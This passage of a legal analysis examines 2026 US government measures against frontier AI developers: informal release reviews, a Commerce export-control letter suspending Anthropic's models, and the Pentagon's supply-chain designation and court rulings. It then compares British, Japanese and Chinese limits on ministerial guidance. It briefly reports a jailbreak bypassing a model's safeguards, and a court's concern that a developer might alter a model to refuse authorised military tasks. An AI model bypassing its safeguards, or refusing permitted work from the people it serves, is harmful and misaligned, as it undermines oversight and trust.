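A developer that sued over a request like the one about GPT-5.6 could easily show some elements of standing. OpenAI would have far stronger evidence of causation than the plaintiffs in *Murthy* had, because its own announcement gives the government's request as the reason for the limited preview. It could also argue that the request would recur, since officials also reviewed its next major model.

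The developer would have more trouble showing that the officials restricted speech. Publishing software can be a form of expression, and one federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Selling access to a model that runs on the company's own servers is less like publishing source code. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a chatbot, to hold that its output was speech. If a higher court eventually held that such output is speech, the developer's position would be much stronger, because the government would have to defend a restriction before publication. Courts normally expect such a system to have clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that the informal system had no published criteria and no appeal.

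The officials' motive would also weaken the developer's case. Vullo allegedly wanted to punish the NRA for its views on guns. The officials who called OpenAI were worried about hacking, and nothing public suggests they disliked anything GPT-5.6 might write. A court could still find that they restricted speech, but it would probably judge a restriction based on technical capability less harshly than one based on opinion. If officials made political content a condition of release, as the Center for American Progress fears they might, the developer would have a much stronger case.

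Without a speech claim, the developer would have to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act and persuade a court that a phone call was final agency action.

#### Why nobody may want to sue

Even a developer with a good case might not sue. The delay to GPT-5.6 lasted less than two weeks, and a lawsuit would have taken months. By then the model would have been on sale, and a judge might have considered the case moot, although courts can hear disputes that are too short to litigate but likely to recur. Winning would also achieve little. An injunction would stop officials from making threats, but they could go on making requests. Damages are unlikely, because officials are usually immune unless they broke clearly established law. An appeals court dismissed the NRA's claim against Vullo on that ground in July 2025.

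The disadvantages of suing would be much larger. OpenAI would be suing a government that buys AI services and controls technology exports. OpenAI's own statements that it took part voluntarily would be the government's best evidence. Leading developers may also see an advantage in a process that smaller competitors do not understand, and those at the August meeting had helped edit the framework.

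Someone else might sue instead. In *Bantam Books*, the distributor complied and the publishers sued, which the Supreme Court allowed because the commission had targeted their books. Justice Brennan noted that a distributor who loses a few titles has little financial reason to fight. A company that wanted GPT-5.6 in June and did not get it is somewhat like the publishers. It would first have to prove that officials, not OpenAI, had kept it off the list. This would probably be difficult, as it was for the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, because officials and OpenAI exchanged the names in private.

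### Using an unpublished standard against a company

The secrecy of the August framework raises a separate legal problem, whether or not anyone made a threat. Under 5 U.S.C. 552(a), part of the Freedom of Information Act, federal agencies must publish their general rules and policy statements in the Federal Register. They must let anyone inspect their other policy statements, as well as staff instructions that affect the public. If an agency does not publish a document or make it available as required, it generally may not use that document against someone who lacked "actual and timely notice of the terms".

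The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974). Ramon Ruiz, a member of the Papago tribe, asked the Bureau of Indian Affairs for assistance after a strike closed the mine where he worked. The bureau refused because he lived outside the reservation. Its manual limited aid to people on reservations, but the bureau had never published that limit. The Court held that the bureau could not deny Ruiz benefits under an unpublished rule, even though it might have been allowed to adopt a similar one openly.

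Under the current arrangement, the government's position is weakest against the developers it left out. Suppose a federal department refuses to buy a start-up's model because the start-up did not submit it for the 30-day review. If the start-up was not at the August meeting and has never seen the framework, it could argue, citing *Ruiz*, that the department is using an unpublished policy against it. OpenAI would have a weaker argument because it has seen the text, but a company that had to read the document in a meeting, without taking a copy, could still reasonably dispute whether it had proper notice of the exact terms.

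The government could reply that a voluntary framework is not "used against" anyone, which would be true until an official attached a consequence to it. It could also say that the document came from White House staff. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that the president's closest advisers are not an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act. But Trump assigned the framework to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the Act covers all three.

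The strongest reply is that the publication duty does not apply to properly classified material, and the order makes the cyber benchmark classified. This makes sense for the benchmark, because a published test would show developers how to score just below the threshold and might reveal which attacks worry the NSA most. That reason applies less easily to the rest of the framework, such as how a company applies for review, how long the review takes and who decides. Section 3 classifies only the benchmark, and officials showed the framework to company employees at a meeting. Officials could not easily call the framework an internal deliberation either. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to treat an agency's correspondence with outside parties as internal when those parties were pursuing their own interests, and AI developers have an interest in how the government reviews their models.

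A successful claim under section 552(a) would still have limited effect. The court would tell the department to decide without the framework, and the department might then refuse the contract for another reason. The claim also would not help against an official who telephones a developer to ask for two more weeks and never mentions the framework.

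## Orders to a single company: the June 2026 export-control letter

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its newest and most capable models. Unlike the voluntary review that Trump had announced ten days earlier, this requirement was based on a statute, which Congress passed in 2018 to control exports of goods, software and technical information. Wilful violations of US export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone within hours. Lawyers disagree about whether the statute covers a person who types a question to an AI model.

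### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only on 9 June, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic offered Fable 5 to all users but restricted Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

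Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It was an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter covered any "foreign person", which roughly means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. That included a programmer in Berlin, a student in Boston on a visa, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

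Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. American customers lost Fable 5 too, although the letter did not prohibit Anthropic from serving them. Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Fortune (2026).

Commerce relaxed the restriction in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption for partners covered only Mythos 5, so the public still could not use Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day.

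When Commerce withdrew the letter, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models, according to Baran (2026) in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The letter had covered only two models, but by lifting it Commerce obtained a promise about Anthropic's later ones. The executive order could only have invited the company to make that promise.

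### The security concern

Commerce gave Anthropic no technical details in the letter. The fullest version of the government's case comes from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) includes his account. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after the company refused. He compared the unlocked model to a working cyber weapon.

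Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Before the launch, it said, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

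Both accounts could be partly right. A technique that exposes only simple flaws in one demonstration may do more harm when experts use it, and Amazon had an obvious financial reason not to exaggerate. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable skills, and more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was obstructing defensive work, according to Baran.

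Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), testified about the letter at a House committee hearing in July. He said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but Kessler said that BIS does not necessarily follow the same process for is-informed letters. He denied that a phone call had prompted the decision and said that the department had made its own assessment of the risk, which he attributed to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

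Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they do not follow the path in the June executive order. Any developer deciding about a later review could reasonably take this as a warning, so it bears on whether the order is really voluntary. It cannot explain why OpenAI accepted a limited preview in June, because Kessler said it after OpenAI had released GPT-5.6.

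### Two legal grounds

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on the regulations that BIS administers under it. Mayer Brown identifies two provisions.

The first is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows interim controls, such as informing a person that a licence is required, and that wording is the letter's best support. But the provision applies to technologies that the government has identified under section 4817(a), through an interagency process with a public comment period. In 2018 Commerce listed artificial intelligence among 14 broad fields when it asked for comments on what to control, but asking about a whole field does not amount to identifying two models. Kessler may be right that is-informed letters generally need no interagency review, but a letter that relies on section 4817 seems to need an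 interagency finding first.

The second is 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws would plainly interest such users, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person in every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of this provision odd and notes that Commerce did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

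Commerce could reply that a narrower ban would not work, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account that appears to be Canadian. This is a fair point about online services, but the same officer could open one that appears to be American, so the argument supports better identity checks more than it supports a rule that divides users by nationality.

### Whether a reply is an export

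Both provisions apply only if giving someone access to a model counts as an export. For people inside the United States, Commerce relied on the deemed-export rule in 15 C.F.R. 734.13. The rule treats a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country. For example, a chip company in Texas may need a licence before letting an engineer from China read its restricted designs. The regulations define a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code, or an oral or written exchange of it.

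Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might be controlling, and the legal case is different for each.

| What counts as the export | Whom the control reaches | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees and partners who can obtain or work directly with the weights | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous outputs | Foreign users who receive controlled technical information | The letter covered the whole models and identified no such outputs |
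| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

A control on the model's weights is the easiest kind to justify, because anyone who has the weights can run the model. But the weights stay on the developer's servers when customers use the model online, so a control limited to weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers. Rozenshtein points out that the company might need some of those engineers to fix the flaw that worried the government.

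#### Cloud software and object code

Cloud computing offers the closest precedent for ordinary users. When a customer abroad runs a program on an American company's servers, the customer sees the results but never receives the program. Companies have relied on BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 to treat such use as not an export, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. Someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 is in much the same position. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

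In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of restricted technology. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. The bill is useful but not strong evidence of that limit, since one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot settle the meaning of a 2018 law.

Harvard Law Review also compares a model's replies to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people mostly cannot read. Software produces object code from source code, the readable form that programmers write. The deemed-export rule covers source code but excludes object code, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. A model's reply reveals even less about how the model works. The exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States, so the comparison supports the argument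 for the foreign student in Boston but not for the programmer in Berlin. The argument for the programmer has to be that the model never left Anthropic's servers.

#### The government's answer from distillation

Commerce's best response is that users can take a model's abilities without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model a great many questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek in China, have done this to its models. If a rival can acquire much of Fable 5's skill through an ordinary account, a rule that protects only the weights leaves an important route open.

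This shows why Congress might want to regulate access, but not that every conversation is a release. A foreign lawyer who asks for help with a contract is not copying the model, just as someone who reads object code has not reconstructed the program. Commerce could have addressed distillation by limiting bulk use or barring particular laboratories. The danger officials described in June was hacking, so distillation would be a different reason for the same ban.

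A theory based on outputs fits the hacking concern better. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and they restrict some technology for developing "intrusion software". If Fable 5 gave a foreign user the design of a working attack tool, that reply might well be an export. To justify blocking all other replies, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous ones. The legal argument would then depend on how serious the jailbreak was.

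#### What a public listing could have done

Commerce could also have listed the technology publicly. An earlier rule on AI exports would have put model weights on the control list, but the administration abandoned it in 2025. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category, 0Y521, which Commerce used in 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. With a listing, Commerce would have told every developer which capabilities require a licence, instead of telling only Anthropic by letter.

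Even a clear listing would be a poor substitute for pre-deployment approval. Export law distinguishes foreign users from American ones, but an American criminal could exploit the same jailbreak. A developer that verified nationality at sign-up could receive an identical letter and keep selling the model in the United States. Commerce's June letter led to a worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic had no such system ready. The Act is much better suited to keeping weights away from a hostile state than to deciding whether a model is safe to release.

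### Why the courts may never rule on the letter

A company with these objections would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). But 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's main requirements, including notice and comment and the usual provisions on judicial review. So although Lutnick's letter had full legal effect, unlike a vague advisory, Anthropic could not have asked a judge to cancel it on the grounds that Commerce had weighed the evidence badly or reasoned poorly.

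Two kinds of claim remain. A company can argue that Commerce acted ultra vires or that it violated the constitution.

Courts still allow the first route, but only within narrow limits. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the D.C. Circuit held that a similar exemption in an earlier export law did not stop it from reviewing a claim that Commerce had exceeded the statute. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a yarn maker in Xinjiang sued after Commerce put it on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour, arguing that the 2018 Act did not allow a listing on human rights grounds. The D.C. Circuit required a clear violation of a specific and mandatory limit, and the company could not show one. In 2025 the Supreme Court likened ultra vires claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

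Under this standard, the dispute over the word "release" might not defeat the letter, because a judge could think Commerce's reading was wrong but not plainly wrong. The missing identification under section 4817(a) looks like a better argument, because Congress made identification a condition of the power. But Commerce would then rely on section 744.22, where the clearest limits on countries and uses come from Commerce's own regulations. The letter could therefore have survived even if it was unlawful.

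Constitutional claims avoid the exemption but raise other problems. A developer could argue that Commerce took away its business without a prior hearing, and the department would answer that the danger was urgent. The developer could also claim that the order restricts its speech. The 2000 appeals ruling on source code would help, because it concerned export controls on encryption, but it is still unsettled whether a model's replies are protected speech.

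#### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

The challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company that used Fable 5 to build and run its platform and had employees in Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to the model and argued that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. Legion asked the judge to vacate the directive and said it would seek an injunction.

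Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its outputs were "informational materials", a term from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The government uses that law to impose sanctions, but the law bars it from restricting trade in such materials. The argument would matter most if officials tried to defend the letter under that law instead.

The government might first have disputed Legion's right to sue. The letter did not restrict access by Legion's American staff, who lost Fable 5 because Anthropic chose to switch it off for everyone. Legion would have answered that Anthropic had no other practical way to comply, and that the letter directly barred Legion's foreign employees in Canada from using the model.

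No judge decided any of this, because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said that other companies building on American AI still faced the same threat. Legion might have been able to continue the case by pointing out that Commerce had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but the cost would have been hard to justify once it had its model back.

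### The Pentagon's designation in two courts

Anthropic did go to court over a different measure. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude under a policy that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, despite his warning that he would then label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model.

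In a social media post on 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Hegseth used two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a separate court, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

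#### The ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic won the California case almost completely on 27 August. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism of the government. She also found that officials had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand.

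The statute, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly refuses a contract term. The Pentagon had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work, and the wrong official had written the risk assessment. That official was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. The day after the designation, he emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

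Lin's ruling on Hegseth's post matters for informal measures generally. The government conceded that no statute allowed him to bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic, and argued that the court should therefore not take the post literally. Lin answered that if an order were unreviewable because the official lacked the power to issue it, courts could never correct officials who exceeded their powers. She held that the post was final agency action because a cabinet secretary had issued an unqualified command with immediate effect.

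Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's directive was ultra vires because it had not shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional authority to issue it. It won under the First Amendment, due process and the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic could not have used that Act against the export-control letter. Lin could examine the Pentagon's four-page justification, its timing and its missing steps, but a judge reviewing Lutnick's letter could have looked at such material only if it supported a constitutional claim. Hegseth welcomed the export controls and linked them to his own dispute with the company, which might help show retaliation. But Commerce also had a specific report of a jailbreak, which would make retaliation harder to prove.

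#### The ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference during a military conflict. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing authorised military tasks. The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

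Part of the difference comes from the statutes. Section 4713 refers to the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. A supplier that builds its own principles into a model fits that wording more easily, even if the supplier means no harm to the country. But Katsas also found no violation of the Constitution, which is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding of retaliation.

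Critics say the ruling lets officials penalise ordinary commercial disagreement. The industry association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, argued the contractors' side in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Pentagon's position is more reasonable when the department acts only as a customer. Even Lin accepted that it may choose another supplier, and an army has good reason to avoid software that might refuse an order.

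The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings in which smaller panels had sided with the executive. If the September ruling stands, officials who want to influence a developer will have a second binding instrument besides the export-control letter. They cannot use it to stop a public release, but a company that sells to the government will have to consider it before refusing a voluntary review.

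## Limits on ministerial guidance in Britain, Japan and China

Britain, Japan and China distinguish requests from orders in different ways. British ministers can publish guidance without a statute, but they cannot use it to create obligations. Japanese officials can ask companies to do things the law does not require, as long as they do not punish companies that refuse. In China, a statute specifies who may create a licence, but the internet regulator runs a "filing" procedure for generative AI that works much like a licence.

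### Britain: guidance cannot create duties

British ministers often need no statute to publish a policy. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of A) v Secretary of State* (2021), Lord Sales and Lord Burnett explained that a minister's discretion may come from a statute, the common law or the Crown's prerogative, the powers the government has inherited from the monarchy. Policies help officials use that discretion consistently but "do not create legal rights as such". A published policy can still restrain the government. If a department promised to answer developers' applications within 30 days, a court might hold it to that promise unless the department could justify breaking it, but the policy could not require developers to apply.

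#### Guidance that contradicted an Act

The best-known case on the limits of ministerial guidance concerns Skytrain, Freddie Laker's planned low-fare air service from Stansted to New York. In 1972 the Civil Aviation Authority, which licensed airlines under the Civil Aviation Act 1971, granted his company a ten-year licence. He spent between £6 million and £7 million on aircraft and crews. After a change of government, the trade secretary announced in July 1975 that Skytrain could not start because it would take passengers from state-owned British Airways.

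The minister tried to carry out this policy through written guidance to the Authority, which the 1971 Act let him give once both Houses of Parliament had approved a draft. In February 1976 he told the Authority not to license more than one British airline on any long-haul route and to review existing licences. Both Houses approved the guidance, although the Lords also voted by 83 to 68 to ask the government to withdraw its instruction on Skytrain.

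Laker won in the Court of Appeal in *Laker Airways Ltd v Department of Trade* (1976). Parliament had set objectives for the Authority in the Act, including that at least one major airline should be able to compete with British Airways. Lord Denning held that guidance could explain or supplement these objectives but could not reverse them, and he wrote that the minister had ordered a "right about turn". Votes in both Houses did not make the guidance lawful, because a resolution is not an Act of Parliament. The minister should have introduced a bill to change the objectives.

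The government also planned to cancel Laker's designation under the air treaty with the United States. It claimed that this was a prerogative power no court could review. Denning rejected the claim because the minister would have been doing indirectly what he could not do directly, and Laker would have lost the hearing the Act guaranteed. The Act did allow the minister to order the Authority to revoke a licence in some circumstances, including for national security, but he had not used that power.

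The judges ruled against the guidance because it contradicted an Act that was still in force. They did not object to a new government changing its predecessor's policy. Lord Justice Roskill wrote that the court had no interest in whose aviation policy was better, and he rejected the argument that Laker's spending could by itself stop the government from changing course. In February 1977 Edmund Dell, by then the trade secretary, told the Commons that he would not appeal (Hansard (1977)), and Skytrain began flying that September.

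An AI advisory that required approval would start from a weaker position than the Skytrain guidance. The trade secretary at least had a statutory power to give guidance to a licensing authority, whereas no British Act provides for anyone to license frontier models.

#### Requirements outside the rules

Officials can also go wrong by putting a binding condition into a document they call guidance. Hussain Alvi, a Pakistani citizen, had worked as a physiotherapy assistant in London for four years when he applied to stay in 2009. The Home Office refused because his job fell below a skill threshold that appeared only in a code of practice on the border agency's website. The Home Secretary had not laid the code before Parliament, although the Immigration Act 1971 requires her to lay immigration rules there, where either House has 40 days to disapprove them.

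In *R (on the application of Alvi) v Secretary of State* (2012), the UK Supreme Court ruled in Alvi's favour. It held that a requirement is a rule if failing to meet it will lead to a refusal, even if officials call it guidance, so the Home Office could not rely on the skill threshold. Lord Hope thought that lists of newspapers in which to advertise a job were only advice and could stay outside the rules. Lord Dyson disagreed, and Lord Hope warned that the safest course was to lay everything before Parliament.

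The victory did little to restrain the Home Office in the long run. Within days it moved the missing requirements into the Immigration Rules. Migration Watch UK's *Supreme Court Rules on the Powers of the Home Secretary* reports that the amendments ran to 288 pages. Lord Hope had already doubted that a parliamentary committee could check so much detail in the time available.

A year later the same court upheld a licensing scheme whose criteria the Home Office had set entirely by guidance. Colleges needed a Home Office licence to sponsor foreign students, and the department could change the criteria at will. Lord Sumption accepted that the mandatory criteria were rules, but the 1971 Act required ministers to lay before Parliament only the rules that migrants had to meet. He held that the power to control immigration included lesser administrative powers, such as vetting sponsors. Ministers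 could not adopt coercive measures without specific statutory authority, but he did not consider the scheme coercive, because no college had to take part.

That last point is generous to the government, since a college that lost its licence also lost its foreign students. But the distinction would matter for AI. Ministers could probably offer developers a voluntary certificate and refuse it to any model they had not tested, but they could not forbid a developer to release a model without one. Even the voluntary scheme would have less legal support than the one for colleges, which rested on the government's powers under the 1971 Act.

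#### When a court will review guidance

The 2021 case, *R (A)*, concerned guidance on how the police should respond when someone asks whether a person in contact with a child has convictions for sexual offences. A man with such convictions argued that the guidance did not do enough to make the police consult him before telling anyone. The court dismissed his claim. It held that a policy is unlawful if, read objectively, it authorises or approves unlawful conduct by the people it is addressed to, and that a policy does not have to state the law completely. The judges feared that a stricter test would discourage departments from publishing policies.

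This test does not fit an AI advisory well. A developer breaks no law by waiting for official consent, so a notice telling it to wait authorises nothing unlawful. The developer would do better to argue that the notice misstates the law. In a 1985 case about contraceptive advice for girls under 16, which the UK Supreme Court later drew on, Lord Bridge said that courts can correct a department's published advice if it is legally wrong. A notice that developers "must" wait would be open to that challenge, but a request to wait would probably survive it.

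British law has one advantage for developers, which is that a court can review published guidance even if it has no statutory force. An American court would first ask whether the guidance was final agency action.

#### The AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI says it has more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, 2026). It tests leading models, some before release, but only because developers agree to give it access. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out in its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the Institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the Institute will see a model before release, or that a company will act if the Institute thinks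 the model is more dangerous than the company does.

The British cases suggest that this arrangement is lawful because a developer can refuse. If a minister announced that developers needed the Institute's consent, the announcement would have no legal force, because the minister would have no statute to interpret and no licensing decision to guide. Nor could the minister lawfully compel developers to seek consent by threatening, for example, to block an uncooperative developer's data centre. Denning's objection to using one power to achieve what another does not allow would apply, and British courts also strike down decisions that officials make for an improper purpose.

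By early December 2026, Parliament had not given the Institute the power to access models or given anyone the power to approve them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in November that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The ten gaps it listed included the lack of powers to obtain models and to halt their deployment.

The nearest thing to such a framework is a late amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government tabled it on 19 October to address AI-related cyber risks, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in the critical comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies, require them to test their models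 and penalise those that refuse. A developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the Bill on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to it on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). The powers Smith describes are mainly for inspection and testing. They could give officials a legal route to some models they now see only by agreement, but they would not create a general requirement for approval before release. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

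### Japan: officials may ask but not punish

Japanese ministries have long steered industry through administrative guidance (*gyōsei shidō*), in which officials ask a company to do something that no law requires. Companies usually comply, often because the same ministry decides on their permits or subsidies. In 1965 the trade ministry asked steelmakers to cut production. When Sumitomo Metal refused, the ministry threatened to restrict its coking coal imports, and the company gave in.

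Japan's parliament, the Diet, set limits on this practice in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993:

- **Article 32:** Officials must stay within their organisation's responsibilities and rely on voluntary cooperation. They may not treat anyone unfavourably for refusing.
- **Article 33:** If officials ask an applicant to withdraw or change an application and the applicant makes clear that it will not, they may not obstruct its rights by continuing to press.
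- **Article 34:** Officials who cannot or do not intend to use a licensing power may not pressure a company by suggesting that they will.
- **Article 35:** Officials must make clear what they want, why, and who is responsible. If they give guidance orally, the company can normally ask for it in writing.
- **Article 36:** Officials who give the same guidance to many companies must settle its common content in advance and publish it, unless there is a special administrative difficulty.

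Some American measures of 2026 would be hard to reconcile with these articles. A Japanese ministry that briefed selected developers on an unpublished framework, as the White House did in August, would need to show a special difficulty under Article 36, possibly national security. A developer asked by telephone to delay a model could ask for the request in writing under Article 35, which would give it evidence that an American developer might lack.

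#### Musashino's water supply

Much of the Japanese law on official guidance began with disputes about blocks of flats. In one case, officials in Tokyo held back a building permit while they urged the developer to negotiate with the neighbours. The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that officials may do this as long as the developer cooperates voluntarily. Once the developer has clearly and seriously refused, further delay is normally unlawful. An AI company that waited weeks without objecting would therefore have trouble complaining about the delay afterwards.

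Musashino, a city in western Tokyo, went further than delay by warning developers that it might refuse to supply water if they ignored its guidelines. The city adopted the guidelines in the early 1970s, when new flats were overcrowding its schools and blocking residents' sunlight. They asked developers of larger buildings to get the neighbours' consent and contribute to the cost of schools. No statute or local ordinance backed these demands.

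The city carried out the threat against a construction company that would not comply. Prosecutors then charged the mayor under the Waterworks Act, which forbids suppliers from turning customers away without a justifiable reason. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. It held that enforcing the guidelines was not a justifiable reason once the company had clearly refused to follow them.

In a second case, in 1993, the Court ruled on a developer who had complied. He wanted to build flats and had asked the city to reduce the contribution it demanded for schools. When the city refused, he paid about 15 million yen. The Court held that the city had gone beyond requesting a voluntary donation, because developers knew that they might get no water if they didn't pay. The judges looked at the city's whole practice, so they did not treat his payment as proof that he had acted freely. OpenAI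 might be able to use this reasoning in a similar position in Japan, but it would need to identify a sanction as concrete as the loss of water.

A developer also has to find a suitable type of lawsuit. Japanese courts can normally annul only an official decision that directly affects someone's legal position, and they seldom treat guidance as such a decision. A company may instead seek damages. In 2005 the Supreme Court made an exception and allowed a challenge to a prefecture's recommendation that a doctor abandon plans for a hospital. Anyone who ignored such a recommendation was almost certain to be shut out of public health insurance, which would have made running a hospital impractical.

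#### The AI Promotion Act

In May 2025 Japan's Diet passed the AI Promotion Act, which mainly encourages AI research and use. Under Article 7, businesses that develop or provide AI products must cooperate with government measures. Under Article 16, the government investigates cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and gives companies guidance and advice. The Act contains no licensing scheme and no fines.

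A Japanese official therefore has a firmer basis for a request than a British one, because the official can point to a duty to cooperate when asking a developer to submit a model for testing. But the Diet attached no penalty to that duty and did not exempt guidance on AI from the Administrative Procedure Act. If the official asked the developer to hold back its model, the developer could refuse, and Article 32 would forbid the ministry to retaliate.

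Publicity is harder to classify. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X to improve the safeguards on its chatbot Grok after users made sexualised images of real people with it, and a minister discussed the request in public. Japanese lawyers disagree about whether naming a company that has ignored guidance punishes it unlawfully or merely informs consumers. For a large developer, bad publicity might be the most serious consequence of refusing.

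### China: a filing that works as approval

China's main rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other central bodies as ministry rules that bind companies. Under Article 17, a provider whose service to the public could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. Officials can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service.

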